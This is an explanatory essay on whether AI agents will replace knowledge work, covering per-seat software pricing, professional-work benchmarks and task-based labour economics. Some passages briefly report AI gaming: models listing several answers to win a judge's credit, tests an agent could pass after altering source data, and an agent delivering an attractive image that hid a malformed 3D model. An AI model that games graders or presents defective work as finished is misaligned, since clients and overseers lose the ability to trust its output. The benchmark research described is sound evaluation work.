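# Whether AI agents will replace most knowledge work, and what that would do to the incentives of enterprise software firms

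## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Enterprise software firms mostly charge customers for each person who uses their software. Many now also sell artificial intelligence (AI) that does part of those people's work. In 2026 Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin, reporters at the technology news outlet The Information, described a paradox in how these firms sell AI. The firms tell customers that AI can automate much of their white-collar work, which should let customers pay fewer people. But customers who cut jobs will need fewer software subscriptions.

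That observation leads to a longer argument. If AI replaces most knowledge workers, software firms that charge per worker will have fewer workers to charge for, while the companies that develop the AI will be paid for the work. The two groups should then want different things from the technology. Several steps in this argument could be wrong.

### Knowledge work, agents and seats

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information, such as analysis, writing, code, advice and administration. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, while a chatbot can explain how to reconcile two ledgers, an agent can open both, find the entries that don't match, draft corrections and submit them for approval.

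Enterprise software firms sell applications to organisations. Salesforce sells software for managing customers, SAP for accounts and supplies, Workday for staff and finance, and Microsoft sells Office. Most now supply their software over the internet by subscription, which is called software as a service (SaaS). Some of these applications are systems of record, which hold the organisation's authoritative data. If a salary in a manager's spreadsheet differs from the one in the payroll application, the payroll figure is by definition the correct one. An organisation needs such a system whether people or agents read and update the data.

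A seat is a licence for one named user, normally paid for by the month or year. According to TechSpot, more employees meant more licences. Firms differ in what they count. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, attributes changes in its commercial Office revenue mainly to growth in the number of users and in revenue per user. Workday says its subscription revenue depends on how many customers it has, how many workers each of them employs, which applications they take and at what price. Its revenue is therefore exposed to changes in how many people its customers employ, not only in how many spend their day in its programs.

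Seat pricing suited software because writing a program and winning customers are expensive, but serving one more user costs almost nothing. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, made this point about costs to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a joint interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. A flat price is safe for the seller when a heavy user costs about as little to serve as an idle one. Buyers liked seat pricing too, because they could forecast their spending from their hiring plans, and investors rewarded firms whose seat counts grew, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing*.

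AI weakens the cost side of this bargain. Each run of a model uses computing that someone must pay for, which is called the inference cost. *The Headless Firm* (2026) contrasts traditional software, whose cost per extra use approaches zero at scale, with AI features, whose cost rises with every interaction. Nadella acknowledged this change in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He said Microsoft went more than a decade without raising the price of its Office subscription, because better hardware kept making the software cheaper to run. But a thousand agents working around the clock keep adding to computing costs, and he now speaks of "real marginal cost to software". So a software firm that adds agents takes on a new cost, possibly just as the number of people it can charge for starts to shrink.

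### Three meanings of "replace"

"AI will replace most knowledge work" can mean that agents do most of the tasks, that they do the work that now takes up most of the hours, or that they eliminate most of the jobs. The shares of tasks, hours and jobs replaced can differ widely.

Agents could take over most of a worker's tasks, or most of their hours, without eliminating the job. A hypothetical claims handler at an insurer works forty hours a week on twenty kinds of task. If agents took over fifteen small ones, such as logging documents and sending standard letters, which together fill twelve hours, they would do most of the handler's tasks but less than a third of the hours. If they instead took over three large tasks that fill twenty-five hours, they would do most of the hours but few of the tasks.

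The effect on jobs depends on the employer. Ten handlers who each lose twenty-five hours have 150 hours of work left between them, enough for just under four full-time people. The insurer could dismiss six. It could also keep all ten and settle claims faster, take on more customers, or investigate cases that it used to approve with little scrutiny.

Seat revenue responds only to the last of the three meanings, or to something close to it. A claims handler who uses the program fifteen hours a week needs the same licence as one who uses it forty. Agents could do most of the work in an office without changing the software bill, as long as everyone kept their job and their software account.

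The revenue argument requires only that there be fewer paid users, which can happen without any job losses. Horasis' *After Software Ate the World, AI Is Eating SaaS* describes companies that keep the same systems of record while far fewer of their people need direct access. A sales manager who asks an agent for the quarterly figures may never open the sales program again, which gives the company a reason to stop paying for that manager's account. But people can also stop using a program directly and remain paid users. Marc Knez of the University of Chicago's business school, speaking in Chicago Booth Review's *Will Salesforce and Adobe Survive the SaaS Apocalypse?* (2026), imagined an agent that works through the applications he subscribes to, so that he stops using them himself but keeps paying for them.

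Speakers often switch between these meanings in public statements, so it helps to check which one they intend. Dario Amodei, who runs the model developer Anthropic, wrote that AI could "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1–5 years". ION Analytics' *The Wrong Apocalypse* (2026) quotes this line as part of the background to that year's fall in confidence in software firms. His claim covers only entry-level jobs, and "disrupt" may mean changing a job as well as ending it. The investment firm a16z argued that businesses would need fewer seats, "if any", but denied in the same essay that this meant the end of white-collar work. Both claims can be true, since a company can need fewer seats in one program while overall employment holds up.

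### The argument, step by step

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents can do most of the tasks in knowledge work, well enough and cheaply enough for employers to use them.
2. Employers then need fewer knowledge workers.
3. Their software suppliers therefore sell fewer seats.
4. Nothing else that those suppliers sell makes up the lost revenue.
5. Software firms therefore want something different from model developers. They would prefer AI that helps workers and leaves them in their jobs, while model developers gain from every task that moves from a person to a machine.

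**Can agents do the tasks?** Agents may do well in trials and still need so much checking that the employer saves little. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the degree of automation as an employer's choice, made by weighing the benefit of automating further against the cost, so partial automation can be sensible even where more is feasible. But an outside supplier can sell the same agent to many employers, and a system too expensive for one company to develop can be worthwhile when dozens share the cost. This is a reason to expect more automation than one employer's calculations would suggest.

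**Do employers need fewer workers?** Employers may not need fewer workers if cheaper work leads customers to ask for more of it, or if people move to tasks that agents do badly. The a16z essay predicts that new jobs will appear around AI. Even if agents can do the tasks, anyone predicting replacement still has to explain why employers would cut payroll instead of producing more.

Milan Shetti, chief executive of Rocket Software, told Fortune (2026) that "if AI improves productivity, the number of users goes down." His company charges by usage, so he was describing a problem for its competitors and had an interest in making the claim. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 40% of IT buyers named cutting seats (per-user licences) as their main way to reduce software spending. Workday lists renewals "for a lower headcount" among the risks to its revenue. Its contracts typically last three years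 or more and customers generally cannot cancel them, so a customer that shrinks this year may not pay less until its contract ends. Seat numbers would no longer track the number of workers if agents needed licences of their own, as Microsoft has suggested they might.

Most of the argument probably depends on whether software firms can make up the revenue they lose when customers need fewer seats. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports an example from the head of pricing at Intercom, which makes customer-support software and an agent named Fin. If Fin lets a customer shrink its support team from 1,000 people to 200, a vendor that charges per seat loses revenue when its product is most useful. To keep the same revenue from seats alone, it would have to charge five times as much for each of the remaining 200.

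But software firms can charge for other things. *The Headless Firm* points out that traditional software competes for a company's technology budget, whereas an agent that does a specialised job competes for the much larger sum spent on wages and outsourced services. A small share of that sum could be worth more than a large share of the technology budget. The consultancy Bain adds that AI may make each seat more valuable even where the number of seats stays the same. Nadella's precedent is Microsoft's move of Office from customers' own servers to the cloud. Microsoft feared that the same users would cost more to serve, but the market grew because smaller customers, in India for instance, could now afford the product. This is only one precedent, though, and agents, unlike cloud servers, may remove some of the users. MGI Research's *How to Pressure-Test the Seat-based SaaS Business Model* criticises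 pessimists for drawing a straight line to zero seats and optimists for talking about "pricing evolution" without doing the arithmetic. That arithmetic has to include inference costs, since a firm could recover all its revenue and still earn less profit.

Whether enterprise software firms and model developers have different incentives depends heavily on whether agents would reduce the software firms' revenue. If charging for an agent's work pays better than selling seats, a software firm has as much reason as any model developer to want agents to take over jobs. If seats pay better, the firm may want slower automation but may not be able to bring it about, because holding back its own agents may just lose the customer to a rival.

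Software firms and model developers could also compete for profits even if no office worker lost a job. Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella why model developers would not end up with all the profit once their models could operate any program as a person does. Nadella answered that the models might become interchangeable. A firm that holds the customer's data and the software around the model could switch between suppliers or train a free model on that data.

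### A neighbouring argument

The seat argument, that agents will replace the people who use software, is often raised alongside a separate worry that agents will replace the software itself. In early 2026 investors became afraid that customers would use agents to build their own programs and cancel the ones they rent, an episode that commentators named the "SaaSocalypse" or "SaaSpocalypse". A company could keep every employee and cancel the software, or dismiss half its staff and keep the software for the rest. Workday's list of risks includes both lower headcounts at renewal and competition from general-purpose agents and from programs that customers create by describing what they want to an AI.

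The theory that customers will build their own software also has weak points. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) observes that software firms have the same AI tools as their customers, and it distinguishes critical systems of record from simple utilities. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) calls the near-total disappearance of paid applications by 2036 an "extreme hypothesis". Kelly's *‘It’s going to make software so much better’* (2026) reports that Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia went further and rejected the predictions of doom altogether, though both have a stake in the outcome.

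### Applications, models and cloud computing

Three kinds of business have a stake in all this, and they count different things.

Application businesses sell finished programs and mostly charge per user. Model businesses, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, sell the use of a general AI model at a known price per use, so their revenue from an automated task does not depend on how many people the customer employs. Cloud businesses rent out computing power from data centres and charge for what customers consume, so they earn money from agents regardless of who built them. In an earlier conversation with Patel, in February 2025, Nadella called AI workloads "manna from heaven" for the cloud business, since one person can start programs that start many more.

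The boundaries between model developers and application firms are already blurring. Model developers sell subscriptions as well as metered use, and OpenAI has launched Frontier, a platform on which companies develop and oversee teams of agents (Built In, *AI Is Eating SaaS Alive*). Application firms buy from model developers. For example, Microsoft built Copilot Cowork, which carries out whole office tasks, on Anthropic's Claude Cowork (Kahn, 2026).

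Microsoft runs all three kinds of business. It sells Office by the seat and its cloud service, Azure, by consumption. It released seven models of its own in mid-2026, owns part of OpenAI and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. If a customer replaces a hundred analysts with agents, Microsoft might therefore lose a hundred Office seats but gain Azure revenue, so the seat count alone wouldn't show the net effect. The businesses also compete with one another for computing power. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had less of it than it could sell, and was dividing it among Azure's customers, its own applications and its own research. His interviewer remarked that an Azure customer might conclude that it was competing against its supplier.

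## How much professional work can AI agents do in tests?

The argument that AI agents will replace most knowledge work starts from the claim that they can do most of its tasks. Since 2025, several research groups have tested that claim with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. By late 2026, the best agent score was 82% on one benchmark of professional work and 12% on another. Most of the difference comes from which tasks the researchers chose, what they gave the agents to work with and how strictly they marked the results.

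### Single tasks with the materials supplied

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers the widest range of jobs. It includes 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a few of the 220 public tasks. In one, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment must quote a price to a prospective client, using a price spreadsheet and some international standards that the agent must look up. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators must combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. Professionals took about seven hours per task on average.

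An expert grades each task by comparing the agent's file with one that a human professional produced, then picking the better one or declaring a tie. Results are usually reported as the share of tasks on which the agent wins or ties. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) cites 47.6%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the top score in OpenAI's first results. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

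For about a year, experts have rated the best agents' work at least as good as a professional's on most of these tasks. Brand and Burnham raise two doubts about the figure. Outsiders know little about how the graders compare the files, especially whether they judge as a paying customer would or go by appearance. Some tasks have also become easier over time. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

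Newer models are harder to compare with people. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval, which uses Elo ratings to rank models against one another and so gives no win rate against people. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would lose about 56 of every 100 comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns (rounds of acting and reading the result) per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It may have done worse because it stopped sooner.

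### One freelance project, from brief to verdict

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from past freelance jobs. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their work. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, each with the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Because graders have to inspect the results in a web browser, the index leans towards design, architecture, video and audio.

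The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the index's developers, follows several projects from start to finish. In one, the client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval). The brief called for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold, based on a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications.

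The agent receives the same brief and the same input. It works on a virtual Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work. It has up to 24 hours and a spending limit, which was $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others. It cannot ask the client questions. A second agent plays a demanding client. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing more to correct or the money runs out.

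Human evaluators then compare the agent's ring with the brief and the freelancer's ring, and each gives it one of three marks. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the agent's work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did. A 3 means that the client would accept it and that it is better than the freelancer's. A 2 or a 3 is a pass, and there is no partial credit. Three evaluators mark each project and the majority decides. They agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

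Fable 5's ring looked far better than anything earlier models had made, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. The ring failed because the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept it as finished work, although a jeweller might well have saved some hours by starting from Fable 5's design.

At the index's launch in 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Fable 5 passed 15.8%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Better models don't explain all of the rise, because the first evaluations limited agents to one hour, according to Brand and Burnham, and to $30 a project, according to Scale Labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agent available today would probably pass more than 15.8%.

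### Finding the materials first

Employees rarely receive exactly the files a task needs. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work openness" for how much an agent has to discover for itself before and during a task. Several newer benchmarks require some of this discovery.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that use the files from simulated projects. Its authors work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data for training AI. Teams of experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers each spent five to ten days on an invented client engagement, sending emails, building spreadsheets and drafting slides. The files from each engagement, 166 on average, became a "world". Experts then wrote 480 tasks set in 33 such worlds and estimated that each task would take a professional one or two hours.

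One of the shorter tasks asks for a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The user says to use the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share in the annual accounts. The division is easy, but the agent has to find the right two figures among all the files. Each task has a checklist of about four items on average. An AI judge marks each item as met or not met, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. On a sample that experts also marked, the judge agreed with them on 98.5% of items.

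The best agent passed 24.0% of the tasks in Mercor's test in January 2026. In September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The later scores come from a revised test. Mercor (2026) had its experts audit the tasks so that each has one findable answer, and it introduced a new judge to stop models from gaining credit by listing several answers at once. Clearer tasks should raise scores and a stricter judge should lower them, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better agents. Newer models may also have trained on the tasks, since Mercor published the first version with model answers. Still, the revision alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise in under a year.

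*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, built from the duties that workers most wanted to delegate to AI. The duties came from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated each duty of their occupation by how much they would like an AI to take it. Reporters most wanted to delegate checking sources. In the JobBench task for reporters, the agent has to compare water-quality data across several years with official guidance, work out which communities are at risk and then prepare the editorial package. In GDPval's reporter task, the agent edits an article from a packet of sources that someone has already assembled.

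An AI judge marks each JobBench task against about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains of reasoning. A chain earns points only if every link holds, so the right conclusion from a wrong calculation earns nothing. The best result on the harder half of the tasks, from May 2026, was by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which earned an average of 45.9% of the available points per task. Li and colleagues found that models scoring above 70 on GDPval scored below 40 on the harder half of JobBench and somewhere in between on the easier half. The two tests use different marking schemes, which may account for part of the gap.

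Ordinary office files can also be difficult for agents. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu collected 1,715 requests from office staff and kept 100 that would suit a junior assistant. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, and took people 2.32 hours on average. Computer code adds points for each requirement met and deducts points for damage the user would have to repair. The best model scored 17.91 and human workers scored 27.79, so such scores should not be read as percentages of a job done. All the models were faster and cheaper than the people. The named models include five Chinese ones and none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the result probably understates what the best agents can do.

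| Test | Who supplied the tasks | Average human time | Who grades | What counts as success | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Human experts | Output wins or ties against a professional's | 47.6% (2025); 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly freelancers, from past jobs | 28.9 hours | Three human evaluators | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (2025); 15.8% (mid-2026) |
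| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 1.8 hours (estimate) | AI judge | Every checklist item met | 24.0% (January 2026); 82.4% (late 2026, revised test) |
| JobBench | Experts, from duties workers want to delegate | Not given | AI judge | Share of points, by complete chains | 45.9% (May 2026) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office staff | 2.3 hours | Computer code | Points for requirements, less damage | 17.91, against 27.79 for people (2026) |

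### Repeated attempts and longer tasks

Most headline scores describe a single attempt, but an employer who assigns the same kind of task every week also needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, 40.0% at least once, and 11.0% all eight times.

GPT-5.2 could do a small set of tasks dependably, passed a larger set some of the time, and never passed the remaining 60%. These failures weren't mostly bad luck, because if each attempt had been an independent draw with a 23% chance of success, GPT-5.2 would have passed about 88% of tasks at least once and almost none eight times in a row. An employer could safely delegate the dependable tasks if it knew in advance which they were, but an average score does not identify them.

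METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In METR's first results, in March 2025, the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, but that doesn't mean it could work unattended for eight hours. METR's horizons for 80% success are much shorter.

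METR's method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, agents' pass rates did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both quick jobs for a professional, yet they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. So METR's horizons are reasonable evidence about software work but not about knowledge work in general. They don't show, for example, that agents will soon manage a day of accounting.

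### Checking the work

An agent that passes 82% of tasks fails more than one in six. Unless it reliably flags its own failures, someone has to check every task. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, checking the agent's version takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the checker spots every failure and redoes those tasks from scratch, the expected time per task is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so delegating saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *h*.

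For a two-hour task, an agent with January's 24% pass rate saves time only if checking its work takes less than about 29 minutes, while at 82.4% checking can take up to 99 minutes. A rising pass rate can therefore suddenly make it worthwhile to delegate tasks that employers had kept with staff. Even at a 15.8% pass rate, trying the agent first on an average Remote Labor Index project saves time if the client can recognise bad work in under four and a half hours.

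The financial results are less favourable. If Fable 5's successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, it would save about $100 in freelancers' fees per project, but its spending limit was $150. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, autoflation, uses the freelancer's price when all the agents fail, and the cheaper of the freelancer and the agent when one succeeds. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them.

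Checking the work is not always easy either. In another project, which included a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures, and a client who looked only at the picture would have missed these defects.

AI judges also appear to be too lenient with newer models. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Employers who try to save money by having one agent check another will probably have the same problem, at least with visual work. AI judges are safer to use with checklists of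 facts, as in APEX-Agents.

Even a well-run automatic test checks only what its designers thought to include. Hua and colleagues audited 25 tasks from APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark for software engineering. One task was to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests checked that the script ran and that a non-empty file arrived in the right place, but none compared the records with the originals. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test.

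### From a test score to a worker

These tests can also understate what agents can do. Mercor's experts tried their tasks on leading models while writing them and made them harder, so the first APEX-Agents scores understated performance on a typical day's work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) went further in *GDPx*, choosing 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, where they expect the most capable AI to pay for itself. The best model scored 12%, which is relevant to chip designers but doesn't show that agents fail at 88% of office work.

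Epoch AI has made the most direct attempt to measure replacement. Its staff turned tasks that they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, into a test and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation and its standards may be unusually high. But its test includes gathering the context for a task, whereas GDPval supplies most of that context.

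Professional work also includes raising issues the client didn't ask about. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes a client who has moved out of her flat and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would keep her eligible for a tax exemption worth up to $250,000. It did not mention, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, which could be expensive if the sale fell through and she had to start again.

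These benchmarks also leave out much of a job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers before building APEX-Agents and found that their core work, from which the benchmark draws its tasks, took up 47% of their time. The rest went to meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Agents may well take over some of the messages and administration, but a high score on APEX-Agents is not evidence of that. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring. All these tests end when the agent delivers its output, whereas an employee may have to answer questions about a report for months and revise it when the figures change.

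Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would change how people do these jobs without ending them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. That seems right for tests like GDPval, but it understates what near-perfect scores on the Remote Labor Index would mean. A client who buys a single 3D model has no job to reorganise, and if an agent can make a good enough one, the client doesn't hire a freelancer. Benchmarks are therefore much better evidence about work that companies buy by the piece than about the work of their own staff. For staff, a passed test only means that an agent could free some of an employee's hours, and the employer decides what to do with them.

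## If agents can do most tasks, do most jobs disappear?

If agents can do most tasks, the number of jobs that disappear depends on how valuable the remaining tasks are, how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and how fast employers reorganise. The first two questions predate AI agents, and economists have fairly simple models for them.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Much of this debate relies on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, producing anything requires a range of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. A job is a bundle of the tasks that firms give to people. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines.

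In the model, a firm's wage bill equals the value of what it produces multiplied by the share of that value that goes to workers, and automation pushes the two in opposite directions. Suppose a research firm sells $10 million of reports a year and pays 60% of that, $6 million, in wages. Agents take over some of the tasks, and the workers' share falls to 45%. If sales stay the same, the wage bill falls to $4.5 million. But cheaper production may let the firm sell more, and if sales reach $13.3 million, the wage bill returns to $6 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks the displacement effect and the gain from cheaper production the productivity effect.

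Automation is therefore worst for workers when it saves little money. An agent that does a $100 task for $95 displaces the same worker as one that does it for $5, but it frees only $5 to spend on lower prices or expansion. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation", and Fortune (2024) reported his prediction that generative AI would be an example. Models have improved enormously since then, but an agent would still fit the description if checking its work took almost as long as doing the task without the agent.

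Workers can also gain tasks. New technology creates work that did not exist before, and if people do that work better than machines, their share of output rises again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. With agents, somebody has to write the instructions, check the results and answer for the mistakes. It is uncertain how much this effect will help workers. A power loom could not learn the new trades it helped create, so people took them up. A general-purpose agent may learn a new office task about as quickly as a new employee, so the task may never become anyone's job.

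### The tasks that remain

If agents do four of a worker's five tasks, the worker can become more valuable. The argument comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Where one bad part ruins the whole product, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others.

When agents take over most of the tasks in a job, they can make skill at the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose a company bids for a $100,000 contract. The bid involves five tasks, the company does each one properly 90% of the time, and a mistake in any of them loses the contract. Its chance of winning is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If agents take over four of the tasks and do each properly 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 86%. A person still does the fifth task, negotiating with the client. Before the agents arrived,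 a negotiator who got it right 95% of the time instead of 90% would have added about $3,300 to the expected value of the bid. Afterwards, the same skill adds about $4,800. The negotiator also has more time to prepare.

This is a sound argument about the value of a task, but we can infer less from it about how many people will do the task. If the insurer in the earlier example kept four of its ten claims handlers, it might pay them more, but the other six would still lose their jobs.

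Pay for the remaining task doesn't necessarily rise either. It rises if few people can do the task well, but if agents take the difficult parts of the job and leave something most people could learn in a week, the employer can hire from a much larger pool and pay less. Satellite navigation did something like this to taxi drivers, whose scarce skill had been knowing the streets.

The multiplication also fails where mistakes do little harm. An internal memo with one weak paragraph is still usable, and a company may accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the cost. And a bottleneck lasts only as long as agents are bad at the task. Agents' scores on tests of professional work have risen steeply within a year, so a worker whose value depends on one remaining task has reason to worry that the next model could do it.

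### How much more would customers buy?

The price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*, is roughly the percentage by which customers' purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. An elasticity of 0.5 is a weak response and 1.5 is a strong one.

Suppose automation halves the labour needed for each unit of output, including the time people spend reviewing the agents' work. This is a demanding condition. If an agent succeeds at a two-hour task 82.4% of the time, it leaves about 39 minutes per task for checking, on average, because people must also redo the failures. Suppose the price also halves. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, customers then buy 2^*e* times as much. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of ½ × 2^*e*, or 2^(*e* − 1).

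Suppose a firm has 100 people who each work 1,600 hours a year reviewing contracts. At 20 hours per contract, they review 8,000 a year. Automation then cuts the time per contract to 10 hours, and the price falls by half. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers send about 11,300 contracts and the firm needs 71 people, 29% fewer than before. At an elasticity of 1, customers send 16,000 contracts and the firm still needs 100 people. At 1.5, they send about 22,600 and the firm needs 141 people, 41% more than before.

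Deeper automation makes the effect larger in whichever direction it was already going:

| Labour per unit falls to | Jobs at *e* = 0.5 | Jobs at *e* = 1 | Jobs at *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | −29% | no change | +41% |
| a fifth | −55% | no change | +124% |
| a tenth | −68% | no change | +216% |

The reassuring results in the right-hand column depend on the generous assumptions that labour is the firm's only cost and that agents are free, so the price can fall as fast as the labour does. Suppose each contract used to need $100 of labour and now needs $50 of labour and $20 of computing. The price falls to $70, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the firm employs 15% fewer people, rather than the 41% more in the simple version. To keep all its staff, it would need an elasticity of about 1.94. Rent, insurance and other costs that agents do not reduce also keep the price from falling as fast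 as the labour does. A firm without much competition might not cut its price at all. It could keep charging $100, sell the same number of contracts and halve its staff.

Once no human task remains, employment falls to zero however much customers buy. Before then, it can rise for a long time. Say agents cost $5 per contract and the elasticity is 1.5. When agents have removed half of the original labour per contract, the firm employs 23% more people than at the start, and when they have removed 90%, it employs 72% more. When they have removed 99%, it employs 32% fewer, because the price can hardly fall further while the labour per contract keeps shrinking. So growing employment in a partly automated occupation is weak evidence about what happens once agents can do nearly all of it.

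When knowledge work gets cheaper, demand for some kinds will grow more than for others. A company that must by law have its accounts audited once a year will not buy a second audit because the price has halved. Software may be at the other extreme, since many organisations have long lists of programs they want but cannot afford. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was apparently making a similar point when he said that replacing software developers with AI may be a mistake and showed "a lack of imagination" (quoted in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*).

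Customers who pay less for audits will also spend the savings on something else, which creates jobs elsewhere. This matters a great deal to the economy as a whole, but less to a firm that sells accounting software by the seat, because the new jobs may be in businesses such as restaurants, where few workers use that software.

### Suleyman's eighteen months

Heads of AI firms have made the shortest forecasts, and the most quoted one of 2026 came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In a February interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, he said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to *Microsoft AI CEO*, a report on the AI news site The Decoder. He said most tasks in white-collar computer work, such as that of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, would be "fully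 automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by some point between February and August 2027.

He had a commercial interest. TechSpot reports that he also talked about "professional-grade AGI", with which Microsoft hoped to win a large share of the enterprise market. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as good as most people at most things.

Press coverage soon broadened the forecast. Suleyman had said most tasks, but *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) extended the prediction to "all white-collar work" in its headline. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers* reported, without caveats, that he predicted the automation of most white-collar work.

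In June, Suleyman appeared on The Verge's podcast Decoder. In the transcript, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, the host read the February sentence aloud, took it to mean that lawyers and accountants would have no jobs a year later, and asked whether that was still the timeline. Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks". He explained that labour economists treat a job as a collection of tasks, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint. Automating these, he said, makes the work faster and "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all".

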